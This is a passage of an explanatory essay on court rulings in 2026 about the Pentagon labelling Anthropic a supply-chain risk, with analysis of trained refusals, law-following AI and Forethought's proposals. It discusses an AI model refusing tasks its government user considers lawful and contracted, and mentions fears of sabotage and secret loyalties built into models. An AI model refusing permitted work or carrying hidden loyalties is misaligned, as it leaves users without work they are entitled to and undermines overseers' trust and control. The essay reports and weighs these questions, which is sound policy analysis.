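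Anthropic was not refusing all military work. When Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label in March, the armed forces were still using Claude to support their bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models and said the company had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems.

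The appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, when it voted two to one to uphold a separate label that the department had imposed under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives didn't matter.

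The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use those products. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the company was weighing its options.

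The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their results. A company can limit how a model is used without hidden access to it, by training it beforehand to refuse certain tasks. The department sees such training as a supplier overruling an elected government, which is a reasonable objection because Anthropic is unelected. But a department free to remove every refusal it dislikes could also remove those that protect civilians. Its promise to stay within the law helps only if someone independent decides what is lawful.

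Law-following AI would not have settled the dispute. Without a treaty against autonomous weapons, an AI that refused only illegal orders might follow an order to control one. Such an AI would meet the department's stated demand for all lawful uses, but it would lack one of the restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep.

Forethought hopes that contract terms could restrain a government because it cannot change them on its own. In this dispute, the government could not change the terms alone, but it could still punish the company and look for another supplier. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose a different one. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies so that no single company can build a secret loyalty into the whole force. That policy would also make it easier to drop a company whose AI refused an order.
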